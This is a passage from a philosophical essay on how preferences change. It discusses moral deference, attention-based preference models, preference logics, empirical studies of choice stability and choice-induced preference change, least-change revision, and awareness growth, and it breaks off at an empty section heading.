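Few people would object to Nora's deferring about a holiday, but deferring about morality seems stranger. Alison Hills describes a woman, Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Nobody would find it odd if she had taken the friend's word for the time of a train. Philosophers call cases like Eleanor's moral testimony, and they disagree about whether anything is wrong with relying on it.

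One worry is that moral experts are hard to identify. We can check a moral adviser only against moral judgements, which are what we were unsure of, whereas we can check a forecaster against the weather. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out all deference. If Nora knows that she always sides with whoever spoke to her last, or that she makes excuses for people she likes, she can have good evidence that a calmer friend would judge better, even without an independent list of moral truths.

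Hills has a different objection, which applies even if the adviser is reliable. She argues that morality calls for understanding as well as true belief. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it and can work out what follows for leather or eggs. Eleanor can do neither. If she gives up meat, she also isn't responding to whatever makes eating it wrong, so her action seems to deserve less credit.

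Defenders of moral testimony reply that the value of understanding may not justify a greater risk of doing wrong. Enoch argues elsewhere that someone who insists on her own judgement when another person is more likely to be right exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged. If she did this, Eleanor would be putting her own moral achievement ahead of the animals. Paulina Sliwa points out that people regularly ask friends for moral advice, especially when they fear that self-interest is distorting their judgement, and that this often looks admirable. Eleanor can also stop eating meat today and work out the reasons later.

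These replies seem strong when a mistake would harm somebody else and a decision can't wait. They are weaker when there is time to think, and they don't justify never trying to understand. Somebody who had deferred about everything would also find it hard to notice when her adviser was wrong.

Even if Eleanor is justified in believing her friend, she may still want to eat meat. For her belief to change her preferences, she also needs a desire, such as the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Michael Smith has argued that this is a poor motive, because good people care directly about honesty or other people's welfare, and caring only about doing right as such is a kind of fetish. But a person can care about animals and also want to hear about any wrong she has overlooked. The desire to do right is then a safeguard, most useful when her more particular concerns have failed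 her.

### Two believers

The two religious believers from the beginning defer in different ways. One, whom we can call Ruth, obeys God because God commands what is good, while the other, Martha, values what is good because God commands it.

Ruth's deference is derived from her belief that God always commands the good. If she came to think that a supposed commandment was not good, she would have to doubt either her own judgement or that the commandment came from God. If she decided that God did not always command the good, she would lose her reason to obey. Raz's test and the expected-utility rule both describe derived deference, since both make deference depend on how well the authority or adviser judges.

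Martha's deference to God is fundamental, so evidence about whether God is a reliable guide to the good would neither strengthen nor weaken it. She can still use probabilities to work out what God commands, but not to decide whether to obey.

The difference is harder to find if Ruth thinks that being good simply consists in being what God commands. She then can't conceive of a command that isn't good, so doubts about God's judgement couldn't make her disobey. Her obedience still derives from her wish to do good and her belief about what goodness is. One could tell the women apart by asking what each would want if she lost her faith. Ruth would still want to do good, though she would need a new account of what it was, whereas Martha would have lost the preference that her wish to do good rested on.

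Deference can also change from one kind to the other. A student may begin by preferring the music her teacher recommends because she thinks he hears more in it than she does. After a year she may want to like whatever he likes, so she would keep following him even if she learned he was a poor judge of music. Or she may come to hear for herself what he heard, and no longer need to rely on his judgment.

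## How agents reevaluate outcomes and actions for themselves

Nora used to enjoy her quiet evenings at home, but they began to bore her, though nobody had told her to stop enjoying them. The utility of staying at home fell, but that doesn't explain why she came to value the same evenings less. According to Dietrich and List, people attend to only some features of their options at a time, and their preferences can change when their attention shifts. Nora may once have thought only about how peaceful her evenings were, and then begun to notice how alike they were.

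### Properties and weights

In this theory, a property is a characteristic that an option either has or lacks. The properties that move an agent at a given time make up her motivational state. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties and stays the same when her motivational state changes. To compare two options, she ignores every property outside her motivational state and sees which of the remaining sets ranks higher. If M is her motivational state, and M(s) is the set of properties in M that s has, then

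s ≤ t exactly if the weighing relation ranks M(t) at least as high as M(s).

Suppose that Nora, at eighteen, is choosing between degrees in medicine, physics and biology. Only two properties could move her: having a great professor and having a lot of mathematics. Medicine has the professor, physics has the mathematics, and biology has neither. Her weighing relation ranks the two properties together first, then the professor alone, then the mathematics alone, and neither property last. There are four possible motivational states:

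| What moves Nora | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Professor and mathematics | Medicine, physics, biology |
| Professor only | Medicine, then physics and biology equally |
| Mathematics only | Physics, then medicine and biology equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

If she cares about both the professor and the mathematics, she prefers medicine because she ranks the professor above the mathematics. If she then spends a summer solving equations for fun and stops thinking about who will teach her, medicine loses its only advantage and she prefers physics. If she hears the professor on the radio and then cares only about the professor, she prefers medicine again and is indifferent between physics and biology. If she cares about neither the professor nor the mathematics, she is indifferent among all the courses.

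Nora knows the same facts about the courses in all four states, so her change of preference is not a response to new information about them. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2009) aimed to account for preference changes that come from experience or from psychological changes other than learning. One of their later examples is a person who used to choose food for its rich taste but, after suffering from gallstones, chooses it for his health. Attending to one property can also crowd out attention to another. Richard Titmuss compared voluntary blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, and suggested that people who think about the money may lose sight of the good they do.

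A change of attention can also reverse a ranking of actions. Suppose Nora and a colleague must each decide whether to help with a shared task. If both help, each gains 2 points. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one helps, the helper gains nothing and the other gains 3. Nora's weighing relation adds up whatever gains she attends to. If she attends only to her own, she does better by not helping, whatever her colleague does (3 against 2 if he helps, 1 against 0 if he doesn't). If she also attends to his, helping gives the higher total, whatever he does (4 against 3 if he helps, 3 against 2 if he doesn't). She now prefers to help, although the gains and her way of adding them up haven't changed.

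### What the theory rules out

In Dietrich and List's theory, a single weighing relation produces all of an agent's preference rankings. They show that this is possible if and only if her preferences meet two conditions. First, she is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties, where a property is salient if it is in her motivational state. Second, her preference between two options stays the same when more properties become salient, provided neither option has any of the added properties. The result assumes that whenever two motivational states are possible for her, the state containing only the properties they share is also possible.

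This makes the theory partly testable. Neither medicine nor biology has much mathematics, so if mathematics becomes salient to Nora, her ranking of those two courses should stay the same. If a talk about the beauty of equations made her switch from medicine to biology, a defender of the theory would have to say that the talk had also changed what else she was attending to.

Further assumptions allow further tests. If at most three properties can be salient at once, an agent can distinguish at most eight kinds of option, because each property is either present or absent (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Someone who strictly ranked nine courses would refute that version of the model. One could also assume that properties contribute separately, so that adding the same property to two options never changes which is better. Dietrich and List don't require this, and Nora's case suggests why. She might care about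 having a great professor only if the course has a lot of mathematics, because she needs help with it.

With a fixed list of properties, the theory can't produce every change of preference. Suppose Nora had always disliked mathematics, and her weighing relation therefore ranked the professor alone first, then both properties, then neither, and the mathematics alone last. Physics would not rank above medicine in any of the four motivational states. If she grew to love mathematics and preferred physics for that reason, her weighing relation would have to change, and the theory doesn't explain how that happens. It would be odd to rule out such a change, since no obvious principle of rationality requires people to weigh properties the same way all their lives. Some people may be more committed than others to their present preferences, or need a more intense experience to change them.

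A defender could add a property to the list. Perhaps physics is also full of puzzles, and Nora has only just begun to think about that. Dietrich and List distinguish properties by their descriptions, so "full of mathematics" and "full of puzzles" can count as two properties even if the same courses have both. But if we can add any property we like, the theory can fit any sequence of rankings. We could explain Monday's ranking by properties such as "being physics as it seems on Monday", and Tuesday's by a new set. Since no property is salient on both days, one weighing relation can contain both rankings, however different they are. For the theory to explain anything, the list of properties has to come from somewhere other than the preferences.

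The philosopher Schwarz raises a related problem in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup is salient would predict your choice as well as a model in which only the taste is. But the colour isn't one of your reasons, and Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, treat preferences as the product of the agent's motivating reasons. Schwarz finds no informative account in their work of what makes a property salient. If we define the salient properties as the agent's reasons, we can't use salience to explain what a reason is.

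Schwarz also points out that many ordinary reasons are not properties of this kind. If you carry an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is your reason, but what you want is to stay dry, and you believe the umbrella will keep the rain off. The theory describes what an agent ultimately cares about, so explaining why you carry the umbrella also requires an ordinary account of belief.

### Is the weighing relation a preference?

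Nora justifies her preference for medicine by mentioning the professor, but she may be unable to justify why a great professor matters more to her than mathematics. The test for a fundamental preference was to ask for justifications until they run out. Here it leads to the weighing relation, which her preference for medicine rests on.

Dietrich and List considered this reading themselves. They imagined someone who can't tell a café latte from an Australian flat white and so is indifferent between them. If she learns to see them as different drinks, she may come to prefer one. We can say that her preferences among drinks as she perceives them have stayed fixed, and that only her perception of the actual drinks has changed. In the same way, Nora would have fixed preferences among sets of properties, and her motivational state would determine which set she sees in a course. In that paper they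 left it to psychology to decide between this reading and their original one, but in later work they were willing to call the weighing relation a preference.

On the second reading, the theory explains how preferences among courses change without any change in fundamental preferences. This makes it closer to Stigler and Becker's view than it first appears. It still differs, because Nora's attention is neither a price nor a piece of knowledge, and Dietrich and List reject the strategy of redescribing outcomes until new information explains every change of preference. Nora's preference for medicine is also an unusual kind of derived preference, because she could have preferred physics with the same beliefs and the same weighing relation.

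An agent can therefore make a mistake that checking her preferences for consistency would not reveal. Dietrich and List compare the properties an agent attends to with those she ought to attend to, by whatever standard one accepts. If Nora chose physics when she wasn't thinking about the professor, her preferences at that moment could be consistent, but a friend might still fairly say that she had overlooked something she cares about. The reminder would give her no new information, but it might well change her mind.

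### Values for actions as well as worlds

People can also reevaluate an action while expecting the same results from it. Suppose Nora, who is travelling to her sister's wedding, has come to dislike flying. She would rather arrive in time than late, and would rather take the train than fly. Van Benthem and Liu built a logic that combines both kinds of preference, partly because philosophers distinguish consequentialist ethics, which starts from preferences between states of affairs, from "voluntarist" ethics, which starts from preferences between actions.

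They begin with two models. One contains the worlds and the agent's ordering of them. The other contains events, including actions, along with her ordering of those and what she can tell apart. Their operation, called product upgrade, pairs worlds with events and orders the pairs by this rule:

(s, a) ≤ (t, b) exactly if s ≤ t and a ≤ b.

One world-action pair is at least as good as another only if its world and its action are both at least as good. The new model keeps even the pairs that cannot happen, so that the agent can still regret them.

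The alternative, utility update, gives points to worlds and to actions and adds them together. Liu (2006), in *Preference Change and Information Processing*, writes the rule as

v(s, a) = v(s) + v(a)

where v is the number of points. Suppose that arriving in time is worth 10 points to Nora and arriving late 2, and that taking the train is worth 1 and flying 0.

| | Total points | Place under product upgrade |
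|---|---|---|
| In time, by train | 11 | Best |
| In time, by plane | 10 | Not comparable with "late, by train" |
| Late, by train | 3 | Not comparable with "in time, by plane" |
| Late, by plane | 2 | Worst |

The two methods give different results for the middle rows, which are her only options if the train is too slow to get her there in time. Utility update ranks flying well ahead, because she cares much more about the wedding than about the journey. Product upgrade can't compare the two, since the plane leads to the better world but the train is the better action. In the longer version of their paper from 2005, van Benthem and Liu gave this kind of case as a reason for turning to utilities, because a huge preference between worlds ought to outweigh a slight preference between events.

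As long as the points match her two orderings, utility update never reverses a comparison that product upgrade makes. If t has at least as many points as s, and b at least as many as a, then t and b together have at least as many as s and a together. Utility update only adds comparisons between pairs that product upgrade leaves unranked. But it needs a common scale for worlds and actions. If Nora disliked flying so much that the train was worth 9 points, arriving late by train would total 11 points and beat arriving in time by plane. Both scales are hers, so she can match them by asking herself how much of the wedding she would miss to avoid the flight. She had no such way to match the two scales her friend might have, one if adventurous and the other if domestic.

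Like the suggestion upgrade, product upgrade doesn't account for how strong a preference is. Van Benthem and Liu show that it reproduces the suggestion upgrade exactly when there are two events, "seeing that φ" and "seeing that not-φ", and the first is ranked higher. If outcomes are scored in points, taking the friend's advice might add 1 to every trip. A wet trip would rise from 2 to 3, still below an evening at home at 6, and a trip that ends in a broken leg would stay far down the list. If the advice added 5, the wet trip would rise to 7 and overtake the evening at home. So utility update can reverse a preference, but product upgrade can't when each world is paired with only one event, because it then only removes links.

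In Liu's main example, a buyer values two apartments equally, at 0 points each. The first apartment's value rises to 1 when a newspaper reports that the government plans a park nearby, then falls back to 0 when the buyer learns that crime is rising in the neighbourhood. Liu uses only one event for each piece of news, but the rule would then change both apartments' values by the same amount and leave the buyer indifferent throughout. The intended result requires two events, such as "gaining a park", worth 1 and paired with the first apartment, and "gaining nothing", worth 0 and paired with the second.

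Liu also lets the points depend on how far the agent trusts the news and how much it matters to her, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

v(s, e) = v(s) + v(e) × reliability × force

A buyer who half trusts the newspaper (5) and thinks a park fairly important (4) adds 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 points. For commands, Liu replaces reliability with the speaker's authority. In a priority graph, a higher criterion always overrides lower ones, but under this points system two junior managers with an authority of 3 each can outweigh their superior, who has 5, if both juniors give the same order.

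Utility update also has a complete logic, with a simple reduction axiom for points. Because the update only adds an event's points to a world's points, a world will have at most m points after an event worth k if and only if it has at most m − k points now. For example, if an event adds 4 points, a world will have at most 10 points afterwards if and only if it has at most 6 beforehand.

The event could be a newspaper report or an hour of Nora's own reflection, but in either case the modeller has to supply the points. It is easy to count the same benefit twice, as happens if Nora gives the train an extra point because she will arrive rested when the 10 points for arriving in time already include the value of being rested. The points for an action should cover only what she values in the action apart from its results, such as keeping a promise not to fly.

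### Choosing the same patient twice

There is evidence that people's evaluations shift when nobody has told them to change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. They described each patient by eight features:

- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
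- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- level of obesity
- hours of work per week after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the body would reject the kidney

Participants made 60 comparisons in each session and could take part in up to five sessions, with up to three days between them. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features in random order and the patients on random sides of the screen to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

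For each repeated comparison, the researchers measured how often each participant departed from her most frequent choice. The average was between 6 and 20 per cent, depending on the comparison. Someone tossing a coin would average about 34 per cent over six showings and 38 per cent over ten, rather than 50, because by luck one patient usually comes up more than half the time. So people's choices were far from random, but on the hardest comparisons they were inconsistent more than half as often as a coin-tosser would be. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

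A participant might change an answer out of carelessness rather than because her values have changed. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight she gave each feature. They then checked how well the models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 new comparisons. With only 60 answers per model, the models would disagree somewhat even if a participant's values were steady. But agreement also fell as the time between sessions grew, which sampling error alone would not explain, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

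The researchers split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups:

| Answers | Models | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their weights |

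A median split puts about half the participants on the unstable side of each measure however steady they are, so the sizes of these groups don't show how common instability is. In Dietrich and List's terms, the people who came to rely on fewer features may have had fewer salient properties in later sessions. Those who kept using many features but reweighted them look more like people whose weighing relation was changing, which the theory doesn't allow. Alternatively, their answers may have been noisier, and they spent less time on each choice than the group with unstable answers and stable models.

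Participants' answers were less stable when their estimated weights scored the two patients more nearly equally, when they used more features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise. That seems right, though a person who is nearly indifferent between two patients would also change her answers more often on close comparisons without changing her values.

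Participants may have relied on fewer features because they were tired and looked only at what they cared about most, or because making choices helped them work out what mattered to them. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. This matters for developers who want AI systems to follow people's moral judgements, because they usually collect those judgements only once. When a separate neural network was trained on each participant's choices in this study, the error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both.

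The study covered about two weeks at most, and the participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions. Larger changes in values may take years, and a transplant doctor's preferences might be more stable.

### Whether choosing changes liking

An agent's own choices might also change her preferences. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice paradigm, in which participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. For decades psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

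Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice can reveal information about preferences that the first rating missed. Suppose that a hundred people each rate two paintings 5 out of 10, but each rating is off by a point. Half of them really like the first painting at 6 and the second at 4, and the other half the reverse. They all choose the painting they prefer. If their second ratings are accurate, the chosen painting rises from 5 to 6 and the rejected one falls from 5 to 4, although everyone likes both paintings as much as before.

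To test this, Chen and Risen had some participants rate the paintings twice before choosing. The later choice couldn't have affected these ratings, yet the score of the painting they went on to choose still tended to rise from the first rating to the second, and the score of the other tended to fall. So a good part of the spreading in the older experiments may have come from their design. *Choice-induced preference change in the free-choice paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reviewed the problem and used simulations to show that noise at each stage of the experiment affects how much artificial spreading appears.

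Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found an error in Chen and Risen's proof, though they recovered the result in a particular case. The example of the paintings doesn't depend on the general proof, so the worry about the older experiments remains. But Alós-Ferrer and Shi also point to experiments in which people choose without knowing which item they are picking. Such a choice can't reveal a preference that the first rating missed, and spreading appears there too.

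Researchers have since run many experiments designed to exclude the artefact. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined the results of such studies in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* and concluded that choosing does change preferences. This now looks like the better-supported view, though the older experiments could not establish it.

It is less clear why choosing changes people's preferences. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable when their attitudes conflict with what they have done, so someone who has turned down a good painting comes to like it less. On Dietrich and List's theory, choosing a painting might instead draw attention to its good points and to the other's faults. One could test that by asking people which features they noticed before and after they chose. According to self-perception theory, people work out what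 they like partly by observing their own behaviour, so someone who rates a painting more highly after choosing it may have changed only her belief about her own taste. If she saw the paintings before choosing, that belief might well be true, and she would have discovered a preference she already had. If she chose without seeing them, she would be mistaken, because her choice had nothing to do with the painting.

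## How the rest of the preferences are kept consistent

Someone who comes to like a painting better after choosing it may have to change her other preferences. Grüne-Yanoff illustrates this with restaurants. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and therefore Afghan to Chinese. Then she samples the Afghan and Chinese menus and comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If she changes nothing else, her preferences form a cycle, like those of the stamp collector who paid thirty cents to get back her own stamp.

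The upgrades for suggestions and commands don't help her much, because they change the ranking of a whole class of outcomes by a fixed rule. She knows only that one comparison has changed, and has to work out which of her other preferences must change as a result. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published a model for such cases in 1995.

### Hansson's four operations

Hansson adapted his model from a theory of belief change that logicians call AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who devised it. In that theory, a person who accepts a new belief gives up only as much of what she believed before as she must to stay consistent. Hansson distinguishes four ways in which preferences can change:

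- Revision brings in a new preference, as when the diner comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan.
- Contraction removes a preference without putting the opposite in its place. The friend's suggestion did this to Nora when she wanted to stay at home.
- Addition brings in a new alternative, as when a Danish restaurant opens.
- Subtraction takes an alternative away, as when the Afghan restaurant closes.

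Contraction can force further changes, just as revision can. If the diner prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, transitivity requires her to prefer Afghan to Chinese. She can't give up that last preference without also giving up at least one of the other two.

Hansson represents an agent by a set of orderings rather than one, and the agent has a preference only if every ordering in the set contains it. This can represent someone who remembers that she liked one of two novels better than *Death on the Nile* but has forgotten which. One ordering puts the first novel above *Death on the Nile*, and the other puts the second above it. Bradley uses a similar device for unsettled desirabilities and calls each complete version of the agent an "avatar".

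### Two possible repairs

If the diner is to rank all three cuisines without ties, she can make room for her new preference in three ways:

| Repair | New ordering, best first | Old comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan drops | Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese rises | Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Full reversal | Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Hansson's rule is to choose the ordering most similar to the old one. It rules out the full reversal, which gives up a comparison she could have kept, but it doesn't choose between the other two orderings. One could include both in the set that represents her. She would then prefer Chinese to Afghan and keep one of her two other preferences, without settling which.

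If her ordering may have gaps, a fourth repair changes it just as little. Grüne-Yanoff measures the distance between two orderings by counting the links that appear in only one of them. Moving Afghan food down removes two links and adds two, a distance of four. If she instead stops comparing Bangladeshi food with anything, she removes three links and adds one, which is also a distance of four. So by this measure, the rule of least change doesn't favour a complete ordering over one with gaps.

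Hansson can break the tie with an index of alternatives that change first. The rule then minimizes changes to the comparisons among the other alternatives, and minimizes changes overall only if there is still a tie. (Grüne-Yanoff at one point describes the indexed items as those to change last, but the measure he explains makes them change first.) If Chinese food is in the index, the diner keeps her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi, and Chinese rises to the top. If Afghan food is in the index, she keeps her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese, and Afghan drops to the bottom. This makes good sense if an event has changed her opinion of one cuisine. A superb Chinese meal should move Chinese food up, and food poisoning at the Afghan restaurant should move Afghan food down.

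*An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022) treats an agent's choice of which old preference to give up as evidence of how firmly she held each one. If the diner still prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi but no longer prefers Bangladeshi to Chinese, we may infer that she held the first preference more firmly. But the superb Chinese meal would explain the same choice even if she had held both equally firmly, so we would need to know what prompted the change before drawing that inference.

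### Reasons for changing little

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for the rule. One is that the more preferences the diner has to adjust, the more work it takes to find a consistent ordering, and living by that ordering may take still more. Cravings and addictions, for example, can keep guiding someone's choices long after she has decided to give them up.

Preferences are also a kind of capital, because they preserve the results of past work. Someone who prefers one long biography to another may have spent months reading both and since forgotten her reasons. Lastly, people need stable preferences to carry out long-range plans, and their preferences are part of who they are.

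The argument from capital applies only to preferences that came from decent reasoning. If the diner prefers Bangladeshi food to Chinese because of an advertisement she has forgotten, there is little capital to preserve. Grüne-Yanoff's principle partly allows for this, because it says a person is justified in keeping a preference that is consistent with her others unless something defeats it, such as reasons against it that are at least as good as the reasons for it. But the diner has forgotten why she prefers Bangladeshi food, so she can hardly weigh her reasons for the preference against the reasons to change it.

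A defeater can also come from the change itself. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and serve similar food. If the diner now prefers Chinese to Afghan, that may be a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi too. Grüne-Yanoff thinks that the full reversal is then the most coherent repair. That seems wrong, because moving Chinese above both of the others also preserves her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi. But the example does reveal a gap in Hansson's model. As Grüne-Yanoff notes, the index can't easily express a condition such as "if this preference changes, that one must change too".

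### Measuring similarity between desirabilities

Bradley's generalised conditioning doesn't determine which repair the diner should choose, because it starts from new desirabilities for all three cuisines, and every repair in the table corresponds to some set of new desirabilities. Grüne-Yanoff traces this to the lack of any measure of how similar the new desirabilities are to the old ones. He tries two such measures and finds fault with both.

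One measure adds up the sizes of the changes in desirability. Suppose the best cuisine has a desirability of 3, the next 2 and the worst 1, both before and after. When Afghan drops, it loses 2 points and the others gain 1 each, for a total of 4. When Chinese rises, it gains 2 and the others lose 1 each, which also totals 4. In the full reversal, Afghan loses 2, Chinese gains 2 and Bangladeshi stays where it was. The total is still 4, so this measure can't distinguish a complete reversal from the smaller repairs.

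The other measure counts how many alternatives need a new desirability. It gives the right result for three cuisines but not for four. Suppose Danish food was originally last, just below Chinese. The diner could move Afghan from first place to last, which changes the desirability of only one cuisine but reverses three comparisons. Moving it to third place, just below Chinese, would also change only one desirability but reverse only two comparisons. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that counting comparisons is the better method, because a change is more drastic the more comparisons the agent has to give up.

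The criticism is fair when a person knows only that one comparison has changed. Grüne-Yanoff thinks that changes often begin this way. For example, he might notice that he has changed his mind about two of the 23 items on the menu at his favourite lunch spot. But if the diner also knows how much more she now likes Chinese food, conditioning needs no measure of similarity. If its desirability has risen from 1 to 4 and the others are still at 3 and 2, these values determine the whole ranking, with Chinese at the top. Grüne-Yanoff grants that Bradley's model contains a lot of relevant information about degrees of belief and desire that Hansson's lacks.

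Least change and conditioning can also agree. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) considers an agent who learns that an event has occurred and revises her preferences as little as possible, giving some of them priority over others. If she gives priority to her conditional preferences and her preferences between outcomes that are certain, she reaches exactly the preferences that conditioning would give her. If she gives priority to some of her unconditional preferences instead, the two methods can give different results. The advice to change as little as possible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which preferences take priority.

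### When an experience is strong enough

Hansson's model assumes that the agent always accepts the new preference, and it covers only which old preferences the agent must give up as a result. Strohmaier and Messerli wanted to explain why the same experience changes one person's preferences but not another's. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics by the same amount. After both see a patient die, Doyle switches to physics while Paris stays in medicine. Neither learned anything new from the death, since both already knew that patients die and had a good idea of how it would feel.

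Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by commitment, which is how hard a preference is to change. Commitment is separate from strength. A fickle lover may want someone desperately on Monday and no longer care on Wednesday. Most people would do little to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but they might have to convert to a religion of poverty before that preference reversed.

An experience in this theory has an intensity and also suggests one or more preferences, here for physics over medicine. The theory then works in two steps:

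1. Consider every consistent ordering that includes the suggested preference. For each one, add up the agent's commitments to the old preferences that she would have to abandon, and choose the ordering with the lowest total.
2. The agent adopts that ordering if the intensity of the experience is greater than the total. Otherwise she keeps her old preferences.

The patient's death has an intensity of 7 for both students. That exceeds Doyle's commitment of 6 to preferring medicine, so he changes his preference, but Paris's commitment is 8, so she doesn't. In Hansson's model, the index is tied to a particular event and marks what that event has made easier to change, whereas a commitment is something the agent keeps from one event to the next.

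Because the first step sums the commitments Doyle would give up, ranking another course between medicine and physics can keep him in medicine. If he ranks nothing between them, he has to give up only his preference for medicine over physics, which has a commitment of 6. Suppose instead that he ranks biology between them, with a commitment of 3 to medicine over biology and 2 to biology over physics. To put physics above medicine, he must now also give up one of these two preferences. Giving up the weaker one brings the sum to 6 + 2 = 8, which is more than 7, so he stays in medicine. It is hard to believe that an opinion about biology would keep him from leaving for physics. Each further course he ranked between the two would add at least one more preference to give up.

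The theory also needs a single scale for intensity and commitment that works across people. Otherwise, "7 is more than 6" has no meaning. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest estimating an experience's intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant it is, but they offer no comparable way to measure commitment. If we infer Doyle's commitment from his switching and Paris's from her staying, we are only restating what happened. Strohmaier and Messerli also describe a version with three levels, in which an experience of medium intensity overturns preferences with medium or low commitment. This version doesn't need exact ratios, but we still have to match levels of intensity to levels of commitment.

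One could test the theory without exact numbers by following the same person through several experiences. If a very unpleasant week on the wards didn't shake Paris's preference for medicine, a milder week that suggested the same thing shouldn't shake it either, as long as her commitments hadn't changed. Repeated failures of this prediction would count against the theory.

Gradual changes are harder for the theory to explain. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015) describe a smoker who gives up cigarettes to be healthy and to stop her friends' nagging. At first she still craves them, but after months without them she has come to dislike smoking, though no single day need have been intense. Nora's boredom with quiet evenings may have grown in the same way. The theory compares each experience with the commitments separately, so a hundred experiences of intensity 1 would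 never overcome a commitment of 6. A defender could say that each dull evening also weakens Nora's commitment, but Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what makes commitments rise and fall.

The threshold does have a sensible purpose. If every paper cut made a philosophy student reconsider her degree, she would never finish it.

### Discovering turmeric

All these models are easiest to apply when the agent knows her options from the start. Cadilhac and colleagues describe someone who has never heard of turmeric and prefers fish to soup. She then eats a delicious soup, learns that it contains turmeric, and immediately likes the spice. She now prefers soup with turmeric to fish with or without it. In Hansson's terms this is an addition, since there is a new alternative, but it also conflicts with her old preference for fish over soup.

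Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* gives a rule for setting your probabilities when you become aware of new possibilities. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, explains it with two examples about the weather. Suppose you give a probability of 0.2 to a cold and cloudy day, and then it occurs to you that the day might be humid or dry. This divides an old possibility into finer ones, so your probability for a cold and cloudy day should stay at 0.2, now split between humid and dry. Suppose instead that you had thought only of cloud, rain, snow and sun, and it occurs to you that there might be mist. This adds a possibility that excludes the old ones, so some of their probabilities must fall to make room for it. Bradley's rule is to keep the old probabilities in proportion, so if cold rain was four times as likely as cold snow, it should still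 be.

For preferences, the rule likewise keeps old comparisons unchanged, and the reasoning is much like Hansson's. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, says that an agent's new state should include the new possibility, be consistent, and differ from the old one only where she has learned a reason to change it. Hearing only that a third horse has entered a race gives you no reason to change how you compare the first two.

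Mahtani found a counterexample to the rule. You are staying in a flat with your friend Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so your probability that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. Under the rule, "the landlord" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, and so must "the landlord" and "Bob". "Bob" and "a tenant" must therefore be equally likely, which leaves a probability of zero that the singer is the other tenant.

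Bradley accepts the objection and proposes deciding which of the new possibilities each old one corresponds to before applying the rule. In the flat, your old possibility of a tenant singing should become "Bob is singing", and the other tenant singing should be added as a new possibility. But if you think that a fair coin always has a lion on its tails side, and then learn that some have Stonehenge, the old possibility of tails should stay "tails", with its probability of 0.5 divided between the two pictures. Bradley admits that we still need an account of how to decide which possibilities correspond.

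The soup eater faces the same choice, since "soup" in her old preference could become "soup of any kind" or "soup without turmeric". Suppose that fish had a desirability of 6 and soup 4. If "soup" means any soup, the discovery itself leaves soup at 4, and her liking for turmeric changes her desires in a second step. Suppose this change raises soup with turmeric to 10 and leaves soup without it at 4. If half of all soups contain turmeric, Jeffrey's averaging rule gives soup a desirability of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and she now prefers it to fish. If only one soup in ten contains turmeric, soup gets 4.6 and she still prefers fish. If "soup" means soup without turmeric, she still prefers fish to it, and she ranks soup with turmeric above both.

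Mahtani suggests that people can have attitudes to things they have never thought of, in the form of dispositions. Bradley objects that a disposition need not amount to a belief. Someone might be disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q", but that wouldn't justify half believing that quetzals can fly. His objection seems right for beliefs but weaker for tastes. The soup eater was probably disposed to enjoy turmeric before she had heard of it, and in that sense her first taste revealed something that was already true of her.

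### Keeping old preferences as defaults

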